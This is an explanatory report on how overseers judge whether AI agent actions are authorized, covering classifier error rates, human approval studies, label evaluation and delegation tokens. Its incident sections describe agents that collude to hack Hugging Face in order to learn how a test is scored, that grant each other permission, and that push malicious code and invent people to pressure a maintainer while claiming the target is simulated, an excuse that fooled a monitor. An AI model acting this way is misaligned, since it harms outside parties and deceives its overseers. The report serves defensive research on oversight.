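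The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
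|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. With both stages, an overeager action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as an ordinary one (83% divided by 0.4%). That is much stronger evidence than most of the overseers in earlier sections can get, probably in large part because of the user's messages.

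Many of the blocks may still be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, among 100,000 actions the classifier would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, a precision of 17%. So many false alarms would be expensive for a DNA supplier, but in auto mode a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry, since the agent learns why it was blocked and looks for another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

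### Danger recognised, consent misread

The classifier missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions and 5.7% of the data leaks. This is weak evidence that authorization is harder to judge than danger, because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which is about one and a half to five times the rate for leaks. The two sets are also hard to compare because the overeager actions came from real sessions, while the leaks were artificial and many were disguised.

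Anthropic's account of the errors is better evidence. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorization. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The request was about the same work but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

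Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined, and the overeager set can't have supplied many. Still, one would expect this pattern if type is easier to judge than authorization. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

Anthropic also tested a version of the classifier that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. It missed fewer overeager actions than any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier could spot dangerous actions without the user's messages, but it needed those messages to determine which of them were allowed. Anthropic gives no figures for this version, so the size of the effect is unclear.

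The labels for the 52 overeager actions come largely from people's reactions to what the agent tried to do, which is an advantage over most test cases in this field. Anthropic found the actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

### Do people do better?

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command would not have run even if the tester approved it.

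The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that the classifier let through, and both allowed the other 110. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

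This result is strong evidence about attention, and a good reason not to rely on people who approve commands all day. It is much weaker evidence about authorization. The command was plainly dangerous and unrelated to the tester's work, so nobody had to interpret a vague instruction. Anyone who read the request carefully and knew what the command did should have refused it. The headline figures also exclude false alarms.

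People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a plan than when they are asked to approve a single command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39% of its plans. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, because a user may just want the work done differently. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they want. That is hard to do with a single command halfway through a job.

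Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions did and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

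These figures are closer to the question of authorization, but they are hard to interpret. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so one group may have had more cautious users or riskier projects. The sessions came only from flagged cases in accounts that had agreed to share data. The model also had to grade how explicitly a user had asked for something, which is the kind of judgment the auto mode classifier most often got wrong.

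### The same upload to two places

Some facts that bear on authorization are in neither the instructions nor the command, but are easy to look up. When a programmer uploads code with the command `git push`, the code may go to the team's private repository, where it belongs, or to a public one, where anyone can read it. The two commands can look almost identical. Before the upload runs, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or on the user's list of trusted places. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives a report on what would be lost.

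Anthropic made these changes partly because of tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings and clearer rules on where data may go. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The results don't show how much each change contributed, but they suggest that a few facts about the target can help a lot.

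Anthropic has taken some decisions away from the classifier. Auto mode is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether a vague remark is consent to a leak, but it still has to recognise which destinations count as outside.

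Similar checks could help in the branch example. The server normally records who last worked on each branch and when, so software could flag for the classifier that twelve of the forty "old" branches belong to other people. That would be a reason to ask what the user meant, though it wouldn't answer the question.

### When hacking is the assignment

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents broke into systems, or tried to, during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had asked for hacking and had turned off the filters that normally block it. The agents' actions were unacceptable because of the systems they targeted, so a monitor that classified only the type of activity would have had nothing to report.

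In the first incident, at OpenAI, each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and retrieve secret data. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for METR, an independent evaluator. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could pass.

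The agents' purpose was closely tied to the task they had been given, so a monitor that identified it correctly could have concluded that they were working on the test, if dishonestly. The target was much better evidence of whether the action was authorized, because the instructions limited each agent to its own target program. Agents noticed the difference, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the samples they checked, Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Recognising the limit rarely stopped the agents. One declined to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued the intrusion. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

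Anyone who had both the instructions and the agents' reasoning could therefore judge authorization fairly easily in this case. But nobody compared the two in time to stop the attack. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and OpenAI discovered this after a July 19 alert about unusual activity involving credentials for one of its internal systems.

Agents also accepted permission from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no more right to use Hugging Face's systems than the first, but its message looks like approval in a log.

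An AI reviewer later made a related mistake. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse them. In one record, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The reviewer suggested that an earlier analysis had overstated how concerning this was, partly because other agents had approved it. Wijk and colleagues considered the behaviour straightforwardly malicious.

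A milder form of this problem arises in auto mode when an agent delegates part of its work to another agent. The second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so a monitor that watches only the second agent would treat the task as authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

### A limit that nobody wrote down

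The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

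AISI's instructions were less clear than OpenAI's. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It hadn't specifically told them not to use it for anything else or not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that a well-aligned model respects the limits it has been given, but AISI had left some important limits unstated.

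A monitor that looked for a broken instruction might therefore have found none. This case is still easier to judge than the branch deletion, where the user may have wanted the agent to clear out the server. AISI could permit an attack on its own simulated network but not on a stranger's software project, so no reading of the prompt could have made the agent's action acceptable. The monitor would need to know who owned the target, not what the testers had meant.

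The monitor would also need to know that the target was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

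Anthropic has seen that happen. It reviewed a separate group of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during hacking tests, after a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later gave the record to a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and the monitor missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

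An agent's reasoning is most useful to a monitor when it counts against the agent. If an agent writes "The user only authorizes target server" while attacking something else, that is strong evidence of a violation, because an agent acting within its scope would have little reason to write it. "This is only a simulation" is weak evidence of innocence, and the monitor should check it against the addresses the agent is contacting. Similarly, the purpose a user states to a chatbot is most useful as evidence when it counts against the user.

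In another of Anthropic's incidents, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew it was attacking a real company. The exercise's fictional target had a similar name, and the prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope. The model assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name fitted, and it almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating the scope clearly can therefore prevent some violations and also help a monitor recognise them.

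Anthropic also checked which of its other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The auto mode classifiers would have blocked two. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which use the simpler method of judging mainly by type of activity, would have blocked all three. But they would also have interfered with the exercise the testers wanted, which is why testers switch them off.

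UK AISI is now adding finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach during these tests, and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions while a test is running. Testers can readily set such limits because they built the network the agent is supposed to attack and know where it ends. But a programmer who asks an agent to clean up old branches has usually not listed what it may delete, and may not know which branches a colleague still needs.

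## How can a judgment about purpose be tested?

Every error rate depends on ground truth, meaning labels the evaluator knows are correct. Anthropic could calculate that its classifier missed 17% of overeager actions only because employees had already identified those actions. Ground truth about type is often easy to get. For example, NIST can score a DNA supplier's sequence screening because it knows which test sequences the supplier should flag. To label purpose, an evaluator can stage cases, ask reviewers for a verdict, or wait to see what people do later.

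### Staged cases

A judgment about purpose can be tested on staged cases, because whoever stages a case chooses its purpose and so knows the correct label. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses this method to study hidden intentions in language models. The researchers induced a hidden intention in some cases but not in others, and labelled each case accordingly. Three AI security researchers then judged a tenth of the answers without seeing the labels. For most kinds of intention, their majority verdict matched the label over 95% of the time.

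That match supports the labels, but it also means that a well-informed reader could usually tell the intention from the answer. A reader couldn't do this if a thief behaved exactly like a hired tester.

Staged cases make it easy to measure a miss rate. Suppose a company adds 100 staged malicious sessions to its normal traffic and its detector catches 80. The detector's miss rate on sessions like these is then probably between 13% and 29%. This range accounts only for chance variation in the sample. The miss rate on real attackers could be much higher if they write better cover stories than the company's staff, or lower if many of them are careless. A test also needs both malicious and legitimate staged cases. NIST's twelve test orders were all legitimate, so they couldn't show how often suppliers ship to malicious customers.

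### Reviewers' verdicts

Many AI safety datasets take their intent labels from people or models that read only the prompt. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) does this, and acknowledges that intent can be "relatively subjective". Its example is the request "exploit this buffer overflow", which could come from a student or an intruder.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students label prompts that were difficult for an automatic classifier. For each prompt, the students wrote a sentence about the user's goal and rated how harmful the request was. Under the guidelines, they were not to assume anything about the user's true motivation beyond what the text supported. This makes the labels more consistent, but they describe the purpose the text suggests, which may differ from the user's real purpose. If a thief convincingly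 poses as a hired tester, the students will probably label the request safe, and a classifier that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

The students disagreed with the dataset's original labels on 27.5% of the prompts, and more often on prompts written to get around safeguards. Neither set of labels is clearly right, because nobody could ask the senders what they wanted.

Adding reviewers reduces careless mistakes but doesn't remove errors that all the reviewers share. For example, Miller, Azrael and colleagues reread the records of 1,227 patients with gunshot wounds for *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding at 3 US Hospitals* (2022) and found that hospital coders had recorded 28% of the assaults as accidents. This may be partly because an official rule requires coders to choose "accident" when the chart doesn't describe the intent. Two coders who follow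 that rule will agree with each other even when they are both wrong.

The rule can't explain every error, because the coders also recorded 22% of assaults as accidents when the chart explicitly described violence, such as a drive-by shooting. Trauma registrars, whose job includes recording how an injury happened, correctly identified 96% of the assaults. So reviewers can judge intent well when the record covers it and they have the time and training to use it.

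### Supplying a motive

An ambiguous request has no correct intent label by itself. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by attaching a motive to each request. For example, a user who wants to know how to make a fire without matches is preparing for a camping trip in the benign version, but in the malicious version is planning a crime in a remote area and may need to burn the evidence.

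OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the requests and motives and checked that they matched their intended labels. There were 280 requests, each paired with two motives, and six people judged each of the 560 pairs. The researchers kept a request only if at least five of the six agreed with the label for each motive, which left 45 requests (16%).

These labels apply to a request and its motive together, since the two versions differ only in motive. Like the benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues, the dataset therefore tests how a model responds to a stated motive, not whether it would detect a concealed one. It also leaves out the requests that people found hard to judge even when the motive was stated. Some of those may have had badly written motives, but others may resemble the cases that real overseers find difficult.

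Zheng and colleagues used 20 of the requests to study how people react to refusals. They asked 480 participants to role-play the motives and rate 3,840 answers. The ratings depended mostly on whether the answer was what the participant expected, and hardly at all on the motive. Participants preferred full answers, but among the alternatives they disliked vague, general answers least and flat refusals most. The researchers conclude that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals instead of detecting intent.

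That is useful advice for keeping users satisfied, but the study didn't measure harm. The participants were only playing criminals, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. Uppaal and colleagues found that vague answers may also be less safe than they seem.

### Later events

A person's later actions can be much better evidence of purpose than a reviewer's opinion. If someone scans a company's network and then sells its customer database, little doubt remains about the purpose of the scan. But this evidence often comes too late to help, and in many cases never comes at all.

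Banks face this problem when they look for money laundering. US banks must report transactions they suspect are criminal, which often means judging the purpose of an ordinary-looking payment. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful these reports are, so the Treasury bureau that collects them can't tell the banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) adds that the government has no complete data on the outcomes of its investigations. A Justice Department programme was building a database that might have helped, but the department closed the programme in 2025.

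Even complete data on convictions would leave many cases unlabelled. A conviction is strong evidence of guilt, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of innocence, because prosecutors may not have enough proof or may never hear about the case.

### When decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees

The cases with known outcomes are also an unrepresentative sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. Researchers can observe whether the defendants a judge releases return to court, but not whether those the judge jails would have.

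D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company he advised that made small loans. If the AI system would have rejected a loan that a loan officer had approved, he could check whether the borrower had repaid it. If the system would have approved a loan that the officer had rejected, there was no repayment to check because the loan was never made.

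Selective labels can make a purpose detector look much better or much worse than it is. In the earlier example of 5,000 exploit sessions, the detector flagged 16 of the 20 malicious ones (a miss rate of 20%) and 249 of the legitimate ones (a false positive rate of 5%). Suppose the company reviews only the flagged sessions, and the reviewers are always right. Because the detector flagged every session they labeled, its miss rate appears to be zero and its false positive rate appears to be 100%. The labels still give the correct precision, 6%, because precision depends only on flagged sessions.

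Now suppose the company blocks the flagged sessions without reviewing them and waits for attacks. The 16 attacks that blocking prevents never appear in the record. Any attacks that do appear come from the four sessions the detector missed, so the detector seems to have missed every attacker.

One remedy is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a new detector would allow 200 of the 265 sessions that the old one blocked, and nobody knows the purpose of those 200. The new detector's additional misses could number from 0 to 200, or up to 4% of the 5,000 sessions. Since only 0.4% of the sessions are malicious, this range is too wide to be much use. The method works better for loans and bail, where bad outcomes are more common.

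Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the ten that an algorithm rates as riskiest, and compares how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. This requires someone lenient enough to provide the outcomes. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, cases that humans find very easy to reject never get an outcome. If every DNA supplier refuses a certain kind of customer, contraction can't show how many of those customers were honest.

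Statisticians can also estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether anyone saw the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome was. Every kind of case must also have some chance of having its outcome seen. The first condition fails if an experienced officer rejects a customer because of something in the customer's voice that nobody wrote down.

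A randomised trial needs weaker assumptions. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes it possible to compare people who decide with an AI's advice to people who decide without it, even if nobody knows what the refused customers would have done. Because the cases are randomly assigned, both groups should get about the same number of malicious ones. Suppose the group with advice refuses 50 more cases than the other group and lets through three fewer malicious ones. It must have stopped about three more malicious cases, so about 47 of the extra refusals were mistakes.

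This works well for loans because the lender learns whether each borrower repays. It works less well for exploits, since the company may never learn that one of its users went on to attack someone. The result also assumes that the decision in one case doesn't affect other cases, which is false if a refused attacker opens a new account and tries again.

### Auditing the unflagged sessions

A company can avoid waiting for attacks by reviewing a random sample of the sessions that its detector didn't flag. This is expensive when malicious sessions are rare. In the example, four malicious sessions remain among 4,735 unflagged ones. If the company audits *n* of them at random and its reviewers are perfect,

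$$P(\text{audit finds none}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{4735}\right)^4$$

An audit of 500 sessions would miss all four about 64% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would have to review about 2,500 sessions, more than half of the total.

An audit of 500 unflagged sessions that finds nothing malicious also leaves the miss rate very uncertain. If 26 of the unflagged sessions were malicious, the audit would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Since the detector caught 16 malicious sessions, its miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 62% (26 of 42).

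Reviewers make mistakes, and when malicious sessions are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed cases. If reviewers wrongly call one legitimate session in 100 malicious, an audit of 500 will produce about five false findings and, on average, fewer than one real one. A company that treated those five findings as real would estimate that it had missed about 47 malicious sessions instead of four. Reviewers should therefore check each finding against outside evidence, for example by asking the owner of the target whether a test was under way.

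The company can find more missed sessions per review by focusing on sessions the detector nearly flagged. But a session with an excellent cover story may get a very low score, so the company also needs to review a random sample of the rest. To estimate the miss rate, it must then weight the results from each group by the group's size.

### Do people agree more about type than about intent?

The best evidence would come from having the same people label both the type and the purpose of the same actions. No such study seems to exist for exploits, DNA orders or exports, and studies in other fields are only roughly comparable.

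In *Social Bias Frames* (2019), workers labelled online posts. Pairs of workers agreed 94% of the time on whether a post was lewd, 76% on whether it was offensive, and 75% on whether its author intended to offend. After correcting for chance agreement, the scores were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Intent was therefore harder to agree on than lewdness, which is a clear type, but only slightly harder than offensiveness, which is a vague type but still describes the post and not its author's aim.

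*Record-linkage comparison of verbal autopsy and routine civil registration death certification* compared official death records in rural South Africa with causes of death based on interviews about the deceased. The official records identified deaths from injury fairly well, but recorded none of the 23 suicides as suicides and only 6 of the 35 homicides as homicides. Most of the injury deaths had vague codes, so the records often left the intent open instead of getting it wrong. Many of those codes were also vague about the physical cause, which is part of the type.

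Scores from separate studies are hard to compare because the cases and the information given to reviewers differ. In *Injury registration for primary prevention in a provincial Russian region*, two independent data entries agreed on the mechanism of injury with a score of 0.93, while Ferrao and colleagues' students scored 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful. But Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, and the Russian registry included every kind of injury. People can also agree well about intent. Two or more of Miller and colleagues' researchers reviewed each of 111 gunshot cases and disagreed about intent in only six. Unlike the students labelling prompts, they had the full medical record and a detailed manual.

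### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators should report where their labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for health data, advises researchers to describe who chose the labels and how they produced them, and to identify labels with a high risk of bias. The same advice suits evaluations of purpose. Evaluators should also report what the labellers could see, because a judgment based on a prompt alone is much weaker than one based on the prompt, the contract and the following week's logs.

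The base rate matters just as much. In a test where half the sessions were malicious, the detector from the earlier example would have a precision of 94% instead of 6%. An evaluation should therefore give the share of malicious cases in the test and an estimate of the share in real use, or a range if the real share is unknown.

Matched pairs, each with a legitimate and a malicious case of the same type, help separate recognition of purpose from recognition of type. If the pairs involve exploit development, a detector that flags all of it would classify half the individual cases correctly, but never both cases in a pair. Evaluators should report accuracy on both individual cases and whole pairs, and explain what differs within each pair, since the only difference may be a stated motive.

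Some cases will remain unresolved, and leaving them out can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of their annotations, mainly because a student had marked the prompt for removal, for example as too ambiguous to label. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of add-on skills for AI agents, instead uses an "uncertain" label, which applies to 29,840 of its 182,699 records, more than three times as many as the 8,779 labelled malicious. The malicious share could be from about 5% to 21%, depending on how many of the uncertain records are malicious.

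The same calculation works for a detector's accuracy. Suppose reviewers can label 160 of 200 test sessions, and the detector is right about 152 of those, or 95%. Its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 76%, if it is wrong about all 40 unresolved sessions, to 96%, if it is right about all of them. The evaluation should report this range and how many of the 40 the detector flagged.

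## What would oversight of purpose require?

An overseer can rarely tell an action's purpose from the action itself, so it has to collect evidence elsewhere. It can check who the user is, ask whether the target's owner agreed to the action, have users declare their plans, and compare what they do over time. All this evidence leaves some doubt, so the overseer also needs a rule for how sure to be before it blocks someone.

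### Knowing who the user is

OpenAI and Anthropic both give verified security workers more freedom than other users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained why, using the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. Because the request doesn't show its purpose, OpenAI began checking the people who make such requests.

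That programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak suite and has two tiers, while Anthropic's has had three since October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe these requirements:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue for defensive work, Red for authorized attacks and exploit development | Defense, Red Team, and Specialized for testing systems such as power grids |
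| Individuals | Blue only, with an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | Defense only, with a paid plan, photo ID and possibly a selfie |
| Organizations | Describe their abilities and planned work, with stronger verification for Red | Give registration details and describe their work, with proof of testing experience for Red Team |
| Number of users | Administrators choose which staff have access | Up to 75 in Red Team and 25 in Specialized |
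| Monitoring | Yes, with zero data retention as a separate arrangement | Data retention and human review of flagged activity, with some exemptions |

Anthropic asks for the most detailed evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply either a client reference or a redacted document from a recent job. Most thieves would struggle to meet these requirements, but an honest tester who started a firm last month would struggle too.

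Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, which greatly limits the help they can get. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialized model available with Red completed 95%. A researcher could therefore pass the identity check and still get almost no help with this kind of work.

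If an identity check works, the company knows whom to ban, sue or report. That probably deters some people, but the company still can't tell what a verified person will do next. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a security practitioner describes getting approval from Anthropic within days. The approval excluded ransomware, but the model wrote some for him anyway. Anthropic has since replaced that single level of access with the three tiers.

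People other than the verified user may also gain access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat reached the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used one member's access as an Anthropic contractor to guess where the model was. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies, but a security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had it.

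Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it or losing control of their account. With 3,000 people, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 95%. With 75 people, it is about 7%, which is a good argument for Anthropic's caps. Security keys and short-lived credentials also help, but they don't stop an insider from misusing a valid account.

Verification also causes problems for honest users. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its verification process and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get it back. Its support staff can't override a failed verification, and the programme isn't available in every region.

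AI companies may disagree about whether to trust a customer even when the customer's identity is clear. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* advises caution about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists defence and law enforcement organizations among the programme's existing users.

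### Permission from the target's owner

Before a penetration test, the tester and the client usually agree on a written scope, signed by someone with authority over the systems. It lists the systems the tester may attack, the dates, the permitted methods and a person to call if something breaks. The tester in the first section scanned past the end of the contract. An overseer with this document could have caught that by comparing two lists of addresses, without asking about motives.

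In a bug-bounty programme, a company publishes a list of its systems, invites anyone to look for flaws in them, and pays for useful reports. The rules often forbid reading customers' data or overloading a server. An overseer can then rely mainly on the target and the method to judge whether a test is authorized, and may not need to know who the researcher is.

The two AI companies mostly rely on what users tell them about permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, whose job is to attack their employer's systems, to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. OpenAI has users agree to act only as authorized. A thief could make the same promises, but breaking them would give the company a clear reason to end the thief's access.

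Direct confirmation from the owner would be stronger evidence. For example, the AI company could issue a code for the owner to publish on the target, much as website owners prove that they control a domain. This would stop most people who have no connection to the target, but not an attacker who had already taken over the server. It would also slow testers down and could spoil a test meant to surprise the client's security team. Ownership can be complicated too, since a client may own the data on a server that belongs to a cloud company.

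A system owner's permission is less useful when the model only gives an answer, because a tester can reuse an exploit on a server the permission doesn't cover. When an AI agent carries out the attack itself, the company running the agent can block it from attacking those servers.

### Passing permission to an agent

Agents often log in as their users, so a website can't tell whether the person or the agent did something. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that identify both.

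*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work using existing login standards, such as those that let a calendar program read someone's flight bookings. The agent carries three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third, which the user signs, sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A website checks the tokens before it lets the agent in.

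Deciding what to write in the third token is the difficult part. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which folders the agent may open. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of folders, but somebody has to interpret a task. Everyday language is also too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings.

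They therefore propose that the user write an instruction in ordinary language, a model turn it into a precise list of permissions, and the user correct and approve the list. "Clean up old branches" would become a list of particular branches, and the user might notice a colleague's branch there before the agent deleted anything. This only helps users who read the list, and Claude Code's users may approve it as readily as they approve other requests.

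Later designs deal with agents that delegate to other agents. The protocol in *AIP* (2026) uses signed tokens that can narrow a permission at each step but never widen it. A monitor that accepted only such tokens would have ignored the "GO" that one of OpenAI's agents posted during the Hugging Face attack, because that agent had no permission to pass on. The system rejected all 600 attacks in its developers' tests, and checking a simple token took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle compared with writing good permissions and getting every service to check them.

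That second task has barely begun. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no production-ready standard let every service trace a chain of agents back to the person who authorized the first one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification of every later agent in the chain. According to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency's project on the subject is still collecting comments.

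Even a genuine token may permit too much. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The software turns this into a general permission to send mail, so the token no longer limits the agent to one summary or to Alice. The mail service would check the token correctly and still let the agent send the summary to Bob.

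A permission can also become invalid after the user grants it. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it. Each has a valid permission to buy one, so together they could buy two. Or a purchase may time out, and the agent tries again without knowing that the first order went through. To prevent both mistakes, the system needs a shared record of what the agents have already done or started.

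*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes such a record for organizations. Before each transaction, the system checks the organization's current list of who may do what, sets aside part of any spending limit, and issues a single-use credential. This would also catch a user who tries to delegate a power they never had. But a company's own records can't establish permission to attack someone else's systems.

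### Declaring a purpose in advance

A delegation token can include a purpose as well as a permission. South and colleagues suggest adding a summary of the agent's goal and a link where websites can record what the agent does. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token contains the stated intent both as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program can easily compare the vectors of a stated task and a later one. However, a thief who claims to be doing an authorized test would produce much the same vector as a hired tester, so a match can show that the user's story is consistent but not that it is true.

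A declaration of purpose is more useful if it contains facts that someone can check. "Security research" contains almost none. If the declaration is "Test the client's payroll server between March 3 and 7, and deliver a report by March 14", an auditor can check the server and the dates, call the client and ask for the report. Requiring the user to declare this before acting also prevents them from inventing a purpose later to fit the log.

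Requiring a case number for each search of a police database could help with insiders like Sergeant Van Buren, who had a valid login. Under that rule, he would have had to invent a number or borrow one from a real case, and an auditor could have asked the investigating officer why the case involved that licence plate. He might still have run the search, but he would have left a specific false statement for somebody to find.

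Such an audit, like the hospital audits Tschantz and colleagues designed, can prove a violation but not compliance. A thief could test the payroll server exactly as declared and still keep a copy of the data.

Random audits work much better against people who lie repeatedly than against people who lie once. If an overseer audits 5% of declarations, a thief who makes 20 false ones has about a 64% chance of facing at least one audit. A thief who needs only one false declaration has a 5% chance, and the audit may come after the theft. To prevent a single very harmful action, the overseer would have to check the declaration before allowing the action.

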